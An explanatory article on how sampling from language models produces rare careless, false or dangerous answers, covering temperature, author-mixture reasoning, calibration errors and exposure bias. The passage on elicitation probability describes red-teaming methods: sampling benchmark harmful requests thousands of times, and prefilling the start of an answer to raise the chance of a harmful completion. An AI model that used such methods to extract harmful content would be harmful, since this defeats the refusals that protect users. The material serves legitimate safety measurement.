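# Rare harmful outputs from language models that sample from the distribution of human text

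## How a language model samples text from a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers fit these probabilities to a very large collection of writing by many people. To generate text, a short procedure picks a next word or fragment using the probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again on the longer passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way.

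A language model usually chooses its text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Nearly all of the answers may be sensible, while one in ten thousand or one in a million gives advice that would injure a person who followed it. Researchers want to explain where these rare harmful answers come from, since they need not match any document in the training collection, and to estimate how often they occur. Even a very low rate matters when a model answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one harmful answer a day on average.

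### From tokens to whole texts

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that may hold 50,000 entries. The network outputs a score, which can be any real number, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then dividing each value by the total, which makes them add up to 1.

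*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the procedure picks "all", the network processes the passage with "all" added and computes new probabilities, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

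That multiplication is the chain rule of probability. Write c for the prompt and x₁, x₂, … xₙ for the tokens of a continuation x. Then

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, … xₙ₋₁),

or, more briefly, the product over all positions t of p(xₜ | c, x₁, … xₜ₋₁). The probabilities of all possible continuations of c together make up the conditional distribution. The prompt c is usually longer than what the user typed, because the developer's own instructions (the system prompt) come first. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Jurafsky and Martin put their length at 1,700 words.

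The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token in a 100-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in 38,000, even though nothing about it was odd. Almost any particular text of some length is improbable, so "rare" is useful only for describing a kind of answer, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts of that kind.

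### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

The network gives each possible next token a probability, and a decoding method then chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model and prompt produce the same output every time. Jurafsky and Martin report that people seldom use it with large models, because its output is generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability.

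Suppose somebody asks how to get limescale off a tap, and the answer so far reads "Use vinegar and". For simplicity, assume that only three tokens can follow: "water" with probability 0.90, "salt" with 0.099 and "bleach" with 0.001. Greedy decoding yields "water" every time. Sampling yields "bleach" about once in a thousand answers, and bleach mixed with vinegar gives off chlorine gas. The rest of the answer then follows on from "bleach", because the network continues from its own output as well as the prompt.

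A setting called temperature changes those odds. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which is the form used in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025). At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the three probabilities become 0.81, 0.009801 and 0.000001. These add up to 0.819802, so after rescaling "bleach" has a probability of about 1 in 820,000. At T = 1.5 the power is 2/3, the values before rescaling are roughly 0.932, 0.214 and 0.010, and the probability of "bleach" rises to about 1 in 116.

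| Next token | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.806 |
| salt | 0 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.185 |
| bleach | 0 | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 116 |

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of notes on the mathematics of language models, includes a proof that softmax preserves the ranking of the tokens' scores at every temperature T. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, all tokens approach equal probability.

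Low temperature is less of a safeguard than the table suggests. Suppose a harmful answer needs ten choices in a row, each between two equally probable tokens. At T = 1 its probability is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, much like the bleach case. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the two token probabilities and rescales them, which leaves them equal, so the answer's probability is still 1 in 1,024. Lowering the temperature suppresses tokens that are unlikely given the text so far, but it doesn't suppress a text that is rare only because it requires a long series of ordinary choices.

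High temperature mostly produces nonsense. Dubois and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, write counterparts to 2,000 human-written texts under various settings. They measured variety of vocabulary, roughly as the number of words a text runs before repetition reaches a set level. The human texts scored about 95. The model's texts scored 28 at a temperature of 0.5, 121 at 1.0 and more than 15,000 at 1.3, and the researchers describe the output at the higher temperatures as nonsensical. Nonsense seldom harms anyone, so the more worrying temperatures are probably those around 1, where one strange choice can appear in otherwise fluent text.

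### Why no text is strictly impossible

The three-token example left out the rest of the vocabulary, but softmax gives every token a positive probability, because e raised to any finite power is positive. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* notes that a token's probability can be zero only if its score is minus infinity. The probability of a finite text is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so every finite text has a positive probability after any prompt, unless the decoding method uses truncation, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) compares several truncation methods.

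Every conceivable text has a nonzero probability, but for most of them this makes no practical difference. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so no realistic amount of use would produce it.

The tail is the set of continuations that are each very improbable but together have noticeable probability. Jurafsky and Martin attribute the weird sentences that plain sampling produces to this tail. In a hypothetical example, if 40,000 tokens in the vocabulary each have a probability of one in a million, the chance of sampling one of them is 4%. If that chance is the same at every step, a 100-token answer has about a 98% chance of containing at least one. Most of these tokens would make the answer odd rather than harmful, and how much of the tail is harmful has to be measured.

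### Base models and assistants

Whose text the probabilities describe depends on the stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next token in many passages of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. This stage produces a base model, whose distribution estimates how human text continues.

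"Human text" here means a particular collection of training text. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as mainly web pages, filtered by developers for quality and safety, with a disproportionate share written by people from the United States and other developed countries. Nobody has a sample of everything that people might write, so when a base model gives a continuation a probability of one in a million, that is an estimate about this collection. The estimate may be poor where the collection has few examples.

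An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has also gone through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked one as accepted and the other as rejected. In their example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted answer explains that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts by suggesting fake expense reports. Training makes answers like the accepted one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable.

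Developers therefore use post-training to move the distribution away from the estimate of human writing. Many people on the web would answer the embezzlement question, in earnest or as a joke, and developers don't want the assistant to give such answers at the same rate. An assistant samples from the distribution of human text only in a loose sense, because post-training has changed the distribution it started with.

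*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the assumption that undesirable outputs are often frequent in freshly trained models, and that post-training makes them rare without eliminating them, so testers may never see them but a large public will. The paper's experiments use a tiny model that writes children's stories, so evidence about assistants has to come from other work.

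### What "rare" and "harmful" need before anyone can measure them

Harmful answers include careless, false and dangerous ones. A careless answer ignores something in the prompt that a competent person would have heeded. For example, a parent asks for a lunch menu for a child with a peanut allergy, and the menu includes satay sauce. A false answer states something untrue, such as that Charles Dickens wrote *On the Origin of Species*. After "Charles", "Darwin" is by far the most likely next token, but "Dickens" still has some probability. A dangerous answer would lead or help somebody to cause injury or damage, such as advice to clean a tap with vinegar and bleach. The categories overlap, since the satay menu is both careless and dangerous.

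Somebody or something has to decide which answers count. This is the harm judge: a person, a written rule or another model that looks at a prompt and an answer and returns yes or no. Write h(x; c) = 1 when the judge marks answer x to prompt c as harmful. The elicitation probability of the prompt is then

P[h(x; c) = 1], where x is a random draw from p(· | c).

The term "elicitation probability" comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query-risk. The p in the formula has to be the distribution after temperature and any truncation, because the answers are sampled from that distribution. In the limescale example, if the judge objects to "bleach", the elicitation probability is zero, 1 in 820,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 116 for the same prompt and network, depending on the temperature and truncation. *Decoding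 as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes decoders in general as choosing a distribution and then picking a token from it. Greedy decoding is the case where the distribution puts all the probability on one token.

The choice of judge can matter as much. Jones and colleagues wanted to know how likely a model was to explain how chlorine gas forms, and they used three stand-ins for harm. One was the probability of a single fixed sentence about bleach and vinegar, which is cheap to compute but misses every other wording. Another was the probability of the word "bleach" given the start of that sentence. This is just as cheap and gives higher figures, but it is realistic only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third was the share of freely sampled answers that contained the keyword anywhere. Jones and colleagues consider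 this closest to what they were after, and it is much more expensive. (It would also count an answer that warned people never to mix bleach with anything.)

In their main experiment, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0 for each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and compared them with a single greedy answer. The requests contained no wording designed to get around refusals. A model fine-tuned for judging scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. Greedy decoding from Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, while 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

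The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so a request with one harmful answer counts the same as a request with 5,000. The share also depends on the number of samples, which can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to 1,000 samples per request, but less safe beyond that.

Large samples also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it randomly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if the model never produced anything harmful. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had a flagged answer, so random false alarms on its output can't have been much more common than 1 in 50,000. They could still be more common for a model whose refusals vary more.

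A cruder judge, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, does much worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers score attempts to get around refusals, used this judge and others on a model's answers to 50 requests, with 100 answers per request sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The judge counted at least one success for every request, but when the researchers read some of the answers, they found incoherent text with words from the request scattered through it.

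## Can a sample be something no human would write?

A model that matched the distribution of human text exactly would never produce a text that no author would write. Real models do sometimes combine their sources into a careless, false or dangerous answer that none of the original authors would have written. Sampling at random from a blend of many people's writing can't explain such an answer by itself, so each case must have a further cause, such as an error in the model or a change to the decoding method.

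### Sampling as picking an author

Suppose that every text in a collection has one author, a. The rules of probability then give

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) × p(x | a, c),

where the sum runs over all authors. The first factor, p(a | c), is the probability that a text beginning with the prompt c is by author a. The second is the probability that this author would continue it with x. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the same formula, with an integral in place of the sum, to explain why base models imitate a varied public well. They read it as a procedure in two steps: choose a possible speaker given the prompt, then let that speaker write.

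A language model has no separate step for choosing an author. It produces one token at a time, with probabilities

p(xₜ | c, x₁, … xₜ₋₁) = Σₐ p(a | c, x₁, … xₜ₋₁) × p(xₜ | a, c, x₁, … xₜ₋₁).

The weights on the authors change after every token, because each token is evidence about who is writing. An author who would never have written the tokens so far has a weight of zero from then on. Although it can look as though a different author might supply each word, sampling token by token produces every text with the same probability as drawing one author and then a whole text from that author. This follows from the chain rule, since multiplying the next-token probabilities along a whole text gives p(x | c).

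Since p(x | c) is a weighted average over authors, it can't exceed the highest probability any author gives x. If every author gives x zero probability, so does the model. Likewise, if no author would answer a question harmfully more than once in a million times, the elicitation probability of an exact model is at most one in a million.

A model that matches the distribution of human text exactly can still be dangerous. If one in a thousand people who answer a cleaning question recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, the model will recommend it at the same rate. Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that this follows from the aim of approximating human text, because what people write reflects their stereotypes and misinformation as well as their knowledge. An exact model would reproduce all of these, but each harmful text it produced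 would be one that some human would write.

Kang and colleagues use the variable "author" to mean a speaker in a particular state, with particular emotions, beliefs and goals, so a doctor at the end of a night shift is a different author from the same doctor the next morning. Human text also includes typing errors, such as 50 for 5, and an exact model would make them as often as people do.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is implausible that a capable model simulates only a single writer, because what people write depends on their surroundings. It describes the model as predicting the output of the whole process that leads from the world to the internet and then, through scraping and filtering, to the training data. The formula still applies, because *a* can stand for any hidden cause of a text, including a spam program or a scraper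 that joins two web pages by mistake. A perfect model of such data would occasionally produce joined pages that no person wrote. The argument below sets aside these faults in the data.

### A wrong dose from two correct authors

An invented example shows how a small error can produce a sample no human would write. Author A writes only "drug X, 5 mg" and author B writes only "drug Y, 50 mg". They write equally often, and both doses are correct.

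With exact conditioning, the model writes "drug X" half the time. It then gives author B zero weight and always writes 5 mg as the dose, so it never produces the text "drug X, 50 mg".

Suppose a model has learned which drugs and which doses occur, but not which dose goes with which drug. It picks the two independently, so it writes "drug X, 50 mg" with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and "drug Y, 5 mg" equally often. Half of its output is therefore wrong, although careful authors used each of its words in the same position.

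A good model would lose the link far less often. Suppose it loses it 1% of the time and then picks one of the two doses at random. Half of those picks are wrong, so 1 in 200 texts about drug X gives ten times the correct dose. Someone who checked 20 of these texts would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistake, but a million of them would include about 5,000 with the overdose.

As the limescale example suggests, the wrong dose is rarer at low temperatures, appearing in about 1 in 39,600 texts about X at T = 0.5 and about 1 in 35 at T = 1.5. But lowering the temperature can also make the wrong dose more common. If author B wrote nine times as often as A, a model that had lost the link completely would follow "drug X" with "50 mg" 90% of the time at T = 1, and every time with greedy decoding.

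### Three meanings of "no individual author"

"No individual author would have written it" can mean that nobody has written it yet. That is true of almost any long sample, and it would be true even of an exact model's samples, since people write new sentences all the time and p(x | a, c) covers everything an author might write. Newness has little to do with harm, but it does distinguish these texts from memorised ones. Checking for it requires a search of the training data.

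In a stronger sense, no human would write a text if no one person has the mix of knowledge, style and intent it shows. An exact model can't produce a single text like this, but its answers to several prompts can together show such a mix. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. If cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography and lawyers most of the text about law, p(a | c) is higher for the right expert on each question, and each answer is still one that some author would give.

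A single text can combine knowledge and writing style in a way that no person does only if the model makes an error, the decoding is altered, or the prompt is one that no human document contains. Kang and colleagues report that when a prompt sets up a speaker with little education, models have difficulty limiting their output to what that speaker would know. The result might be a schoolchild's prose with a pharmacist's facts, which is odd but mostly harmless. A pharmacist's prose with a schoolchild's knowledge is more dangerous. People who write fluently about pharmaceuticals usually know the correct dose, so a reader who relies on that connection will trust "drug X, 50 mg" even if the dose is wrong.

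Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can combine facts when no single author knows them all. They took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones and divided the facts into 5,000 areas. Each simulated expert knew one area and wrote only true statements about it. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on this writing, then asked it questions that needed two facts from different areas, like "In which country was the director of this film born?" In that example, one expert knows who the director is and another knows where the director was born.

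The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for simple guessing rules based on which names occur together. When it could write out the intermediate step, it passed 60%. Its correct answers therefore included truths that no author in the collection could have stated. Without the intermediate step, it also answered about two thirds of the questions wrongly, although no author in the collection had written a falsehood. Honest authors would have replied that they didn't know, but the training texts contained no such replies. The model was small and its world artificial, so these rates don't carry over to a chatbot, but they do establish that a model can produce false statements even when its training texts contain none.

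The test questions never occurred in training, so the training text does not define exact probabilities for their answers. The conditional probability p(x | c) is the probability of c followed by x, divided by the probability of c. If no document contains c, both probabilities are zero in the collection and the ratio is undefined. The network still returns probabilities, but they come from how it generalises, and there is no human frequency to compare them with. Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as a supposition that its tokens exist somewhere in the world, so the answer depends on which sources the model assigns high probability. An error in the prompt can shift that probability towards careless or hostile writers.

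The remaining meaning of "something no human would write" is text that nobody would have sent in that situation after rereading it. An exact model can produce such text. Suppose somebody types only "Is it safe to take two of these?" On a web forum, the reply "Yes, two is fine" might come from a person who had read earlier posts naming the tablets. An exact model could give the same reply with the same probability to someone holding a different packet, and the person on the forum would not have sent it to that reader.

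Hubinger and colleagues describe a general limitation: a user can condition a model on observations, such as the text of a question, but not directly on the facts behind them. In the formula, the model averages over all the situations that fit the prompt, and the answer that suits most of them may injure someone in one of the others.

People also reread a message and delete mistakes before they send it, whereas plain sampling adds tokens and never revises them. This wouldn't matter for an exact model, because published text already reflects its authors' corrections. But if a model with errors produces the "50 mg", it stays in the output unless a developer has added a step to remove it.

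### Inferring an author and playing a role

The author formula is an identity, so it holds whether or not the network stores anything that resembles an author. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that networks do store something like one, because a model has to estimate what the writer believes and wants to predict the next word well. Those estimates then shape the text it generates.

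Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on the articles with no information about who wrote which. Of the articles he then sampled from the network, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal values halfway through an article.

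The formula predicts roughly a third for each kind. The extra three percentage points for authors who believed both sets may be due to chance, but the drug-dose error would also show up there, because an article that starts with one author's beliefs and drifts into another's looks exactly like the work of somebody who believes both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network tracks its authors, but much weaker evidence that it never mixes them.

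Andreas also describes an experiment on real text, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable and predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly.

The tracking can fail. Andreas quotes a passage from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in which the narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. Each sentence is ordinary, but no author with a consistent memory would write them together. The decoding was greedy, so an unlucky draw from the tail can't explain the contradiction. Andreas suggests several causes, including training texts that aren't labeled with their authors' beliefs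 and a context too short to describe a whole person. The example is from 2022, so it doesn't show how often current models make this kind of error.

As the text goes along, sampling also determines what kind of writer the model imitates. In another of Andreas's examples, the text so far reads "The best evidence that rutabegas are", and the next word happens to be "sentient". A good model must now continue as a writer who believes this, however rare such writers are. One improbable token can thus lead to a long, internally consistent text.

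*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots in similar terms, comparing a dialogue model to an improvising actor with no fixed part. According to the paper, the model maintains a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object at the start and keeps to it, while a model picks nothing and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the answers.

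For an exact model, this late choice would make no difference to any single game. Somebody who chose a cat at the beginning and a model that arrives at "cat" at the end would produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. The difference appears when the model makes errors. It has no chosen object to keep its answers in line, so it can end a game with twenty answers that fit no object at all. (Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could record its choice in hidden notes, which would largely solve the problem for this game.)

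They also suggest classifying false statements by regenerating the answer. Repeated answers will differ widely if the model is making something up, but will hardly vary if its weights contain wrong information. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions. The wrong dose that appears in 1 of 200 texts fits neither description, because regenerating the answer would nearly always give the correct dose.

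Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models and call the effect of later training unclear. Kang and colleagues, however, argue that after post-training, the personality in an assistant's text depends little on the prompt, so the assistant no longer behaves like a mixture of human speakers. Developers designed its voice, though its knowledge still comes from everyone whose writing it was trained on.

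### Outperforming every author

Text that no author would produce can also be better than anything the authors produce. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions for this. It assumes that every author is equally likely to answer any given question, and that each answer earns a score. An exact model's average score is then the average of the authors' scores, so it can't be higher than the best author's or lower than the worst author's.

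At low temperature, a model can give a set of answers that none of the people it models would give. Suppose three students each know the answers to two of three questions, and each misses a different one. Two of the three students then answer each question correctly. Sampling at T = 1 from an exact model of these students gets each question right two thirds of the time, which is no better than a student. Greedy decoding picks the majority answer and gets all three right. This works only if each question is in a separate prompt, because in a single exam paper the earlier answers would reveal which student was writing, and an exact model would then make that student's mistake.

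Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in Lichess games between players rated below a limit. The models received the moves as text, with no rules and no picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't outperform the players in its training games.

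In an analysis of 100 games, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average compared with T = 1, and by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where the low temperature avoided blunders that individual players make. They think the model with the 1500 limit didn't improve because stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel. They claim only that errors cancel, and say they have no evidence of solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

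Errors can largely cancel out when they are independent. In another of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, because the 20 or so experts who knew a given fact agreed on it, while the others held different false beliefs. At T = 1 its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

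Low temperature helps against an individual's slips but does harm when most authors share a misconception, because the model then repeats it every time. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often do share misconceptions. High temperature makes slips more common, as in the limescale example, and can make a model slip more often than any of the people who wrote its training text.

### Christiano's objection to mimicry

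In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that real systems can't imitate people exactly, and that inexact imitation lacks the promise of exact imitation as a route to safe AI. Exact imitation looks promising if it rules out anything that no human would do. Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. An exact copycat would never devise an elaborate plot unless its user would have done so in its place.

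His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. A robot that always knocks them over matches the person's behaviour 5% of the time, while one that always stacks them never matches it, because the person never works that slowly. By this measure, the best imitation is to fail every time, even though anybody would prefer the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

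Language models don't fail in quite this way, because pretraining uses a different measure. It penalises a model heavily for giving human text too little probability, but only lightly for giving some probability to text that no human would write. A model with limited capacity is thus more likely to produce some strange text as well as a wide range of human-like text than to produce only a narrow range of human-like text. Christiano's general point still applies that what an imperfect imitator does depends on how it approximates a target it can't reach.

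The objection doesn't settle how bad the results could be. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Even if they are right, a model could give a wrong drug dose, because that error requires no plan or hidden aim.

The room for such errors depends on how closely real models match human text. Kang and colleagues compared model and human text in online discussions and in users' messages to chatbots, with eight continuations for each of 1,024 conversations per source. They used MAUVE, a score that sorts texts into groups by similarity and compares how often human and model texts fall into each group, with 1 meaning no detectable difference. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower. The base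 models also occasionally gave replies that didn't belong in the conversation. Such a score is poorly suited to measuring rare harm, because 8,192 samples would often miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 texts, and "drug X, 50 mg" would probably fall into the same group as "drug X, 5 mg".

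## How errors in the model favour text unlike human writing

A model that matched the distribution of human text exactly would write only what some person would write, so text that nobody would write must come from the model's errors. Training biases these errors, so that models tend to give too little probability to unusual sentences that people might well write and too much to garbled ones.

### Why a model has to hedge

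Most sentences are new. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a pond in a Montreal park "filled to the brim with Diet Coke". Probably nobody had written that before, yet it is far more probable than a string like "Certain nak indicate liberationing". The training data is unlikely to contain either, so a model can't learn which is more probable by counting how often each appears.

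The Good–Turing estimate is a statistical rule that estimates the probability that the next item will be new from the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once. If 300,000 of the first million phrases in a collection occurred only once, the next phrase has about a 30% chance of being new. LeBrun and colleagues applied the rule to OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, and found that the chance of meeting a new phrase was still considerable after more than ten million phrases of three or more words.

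A model therefore has to reserve some probability for text it has never seen, and the training penalty favours reserving plenty. Reserving 1% of the probability adds about 0.01 to the penalty on each token. If a token turns up that the model gave a probability of one in a billion, the penalty is about 21, as much as the 1% reserve adds over 2,000 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues add that developers often train a model on each passage only once, so the text keeps being new to the model and the reserve keeps reducing the penalty. Although some of the reserved probability falls on sentences that people go on to write, some falls on sentences they never would.

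### A test against known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues created an artificial language in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They trained GPT-2-medium, an OpenAI design with about 355 million parameters, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText, and used its output at a temperature of 0.85 as the language.

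Next they trained new models on a million sentences sampled from this language. Some were GPT-2 models of different sizes and one was an LSTM, an older type of network. They scored 500,000 fresh sentences and defined the error on a sentence x as

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x),

where p_L is the true probability and p_M is the new model's estimate. A negative error means that the model gives the sentence too little probability.

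The new models underestimated the probability of most of the genuine sentences, and did so more severely for rarer ones. Some underestimation is inevitable, because this error, averaged over sentences from the language, is negative for every model that isn't exact. The increase with rarity is more informative. Rare sentences are usually long, so small errors add up over more tokens, but LeBrun and colleagues found larger errors on long sentences than the average error per token would predict.

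To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers damaged each test sentence up to 30 times over, each time swapping two tokens or deleting, inserting or replacing one. The model gave heavily damaged sentences and random strings of tokens more probability than they had in the artificial language. The missing probability had not gone to the most common sentences.

The model's probabilities for sentences with only a little damage were about right or still too low. An answer with one dangerous word in otherwise normal prose is more like these sentences than like gibberish, so the experiment is better evidence about gibberish than about plausible mistakes. The experiment also compares probabilities one sentence at a time. If a garbled sentence has a true probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ and the model gives it 10⁻⁷⁰, the estimate is 10¹⁰ times too high, but the model will still almost certainly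 never produce that sentence. The risk depends on the total probability of all such sentences, which can't be worked out from these ratios.

After about five passes through the same million sentences, GPT-2-medium matched their true probabilities almost perfectly, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. When the researchers supplied 30 million fresh sentences instead, this error shrank and then levelled off. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 models didn't eliminate the error either.

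The error was worse for artificial languages with fewer likely continuations at each step. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that models spread probability too evenly over possible texts. If they also do this with human writing, the error would matter most where few continuations are acceptable, such as after the name of a drug.

The artificial language was only a rough imitation of English. For example, one of its "genuine" sentences mentions a woman and "her husband, elizabeth bailey". LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that real language probably has more structure, though they suspect the extra structure makes it harder to learn.

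### Do larger models make the same errors?

These models are tiny by current standards, and none had been post-trained, so they can't show how much probability a current assistant gives to malformed text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters, using a measure that doesn't require the true probabilities. They averaged the negative log probability that a model gives each token, first over human text (the log loss) and then over the model's own samples (the entropy). The two averages are equal if the model matches the distribution of human text exactly. Entropy above the log loss is associated with incoherent text, and entropy below it with repetitive text.

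The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly through the text. On the models' own text, the entropy rose, so the gap between the two widened as the text got longer. For articles and stories, the gap shrank only as about the −0.05 power of model size. Cao and colleagues calculate that even at a power of −0.1, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. For programs, the power was about −0.3, a slow but useful rate of improvement.

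Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model whose output goes wrong whenever it produces a word it saw only once in training. Suppose the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training words, the chance of producing a word seen once is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1). In their articles and stories, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps, because a larger collection keeps bringing in new rare words. In programs, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, so the chance falls faster as data is added. The match with the experiments is encouraging, but it covers only three datasets, and they say more are needed.

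Instruction tuning, however, lowered the entropy, which fell below the log loss in the largest models. This helps to explain why assistants write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. But a coherent answer can still be dangerous, and these averages, like the MAUVE scores, are weak evidence about rare errors.

### Continuing from a mistake

In pretraining, the network always predicts the next token of human text, however poor its earlier predictions were. When it generates text, it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality "exposure bias".

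Under the simple assumption that each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of containing at least one bad token. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used an argument of this form to claim that models which write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens are neither equally important nor independent. They cite a measurement by other researchers in which only about 9% of tokens depended noticeably on distant context. They call these key tokens, and propose

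P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k of the n tokens are key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. If only 90 of the 1,000 tokens matter, each with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 63% to about 9%. If key tokens go wrong 1% of the time, however, it is back at 60%. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured all these quantities together on one benchmark, so their formula shows why the simple calculation is unreliable without supplying a better number.

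They also argue that errors cluster. When a key token is wrong, the tokens after it fit the mistake, so the result is fluent but wrong, as in Andreas's example of the sentient rutabagas.

To measure the effect of a model's own mistakes, researchers have to separate it from errors the model would make anyway. *DistillLens* (2026), a study of small "student" models that learn to imitate a larger "teacher", does this with a formula. Let R(l) be the student's total error over l tokens when it continues its own text, and ε(l) its average error per token when it does not. The excess error is (R(l) − l × ε(l)) / (l × ε(l)), expressed as a percentage. If the student's total error is 3 and the baseline, l × ε(l), is 2, the excess is 50%.

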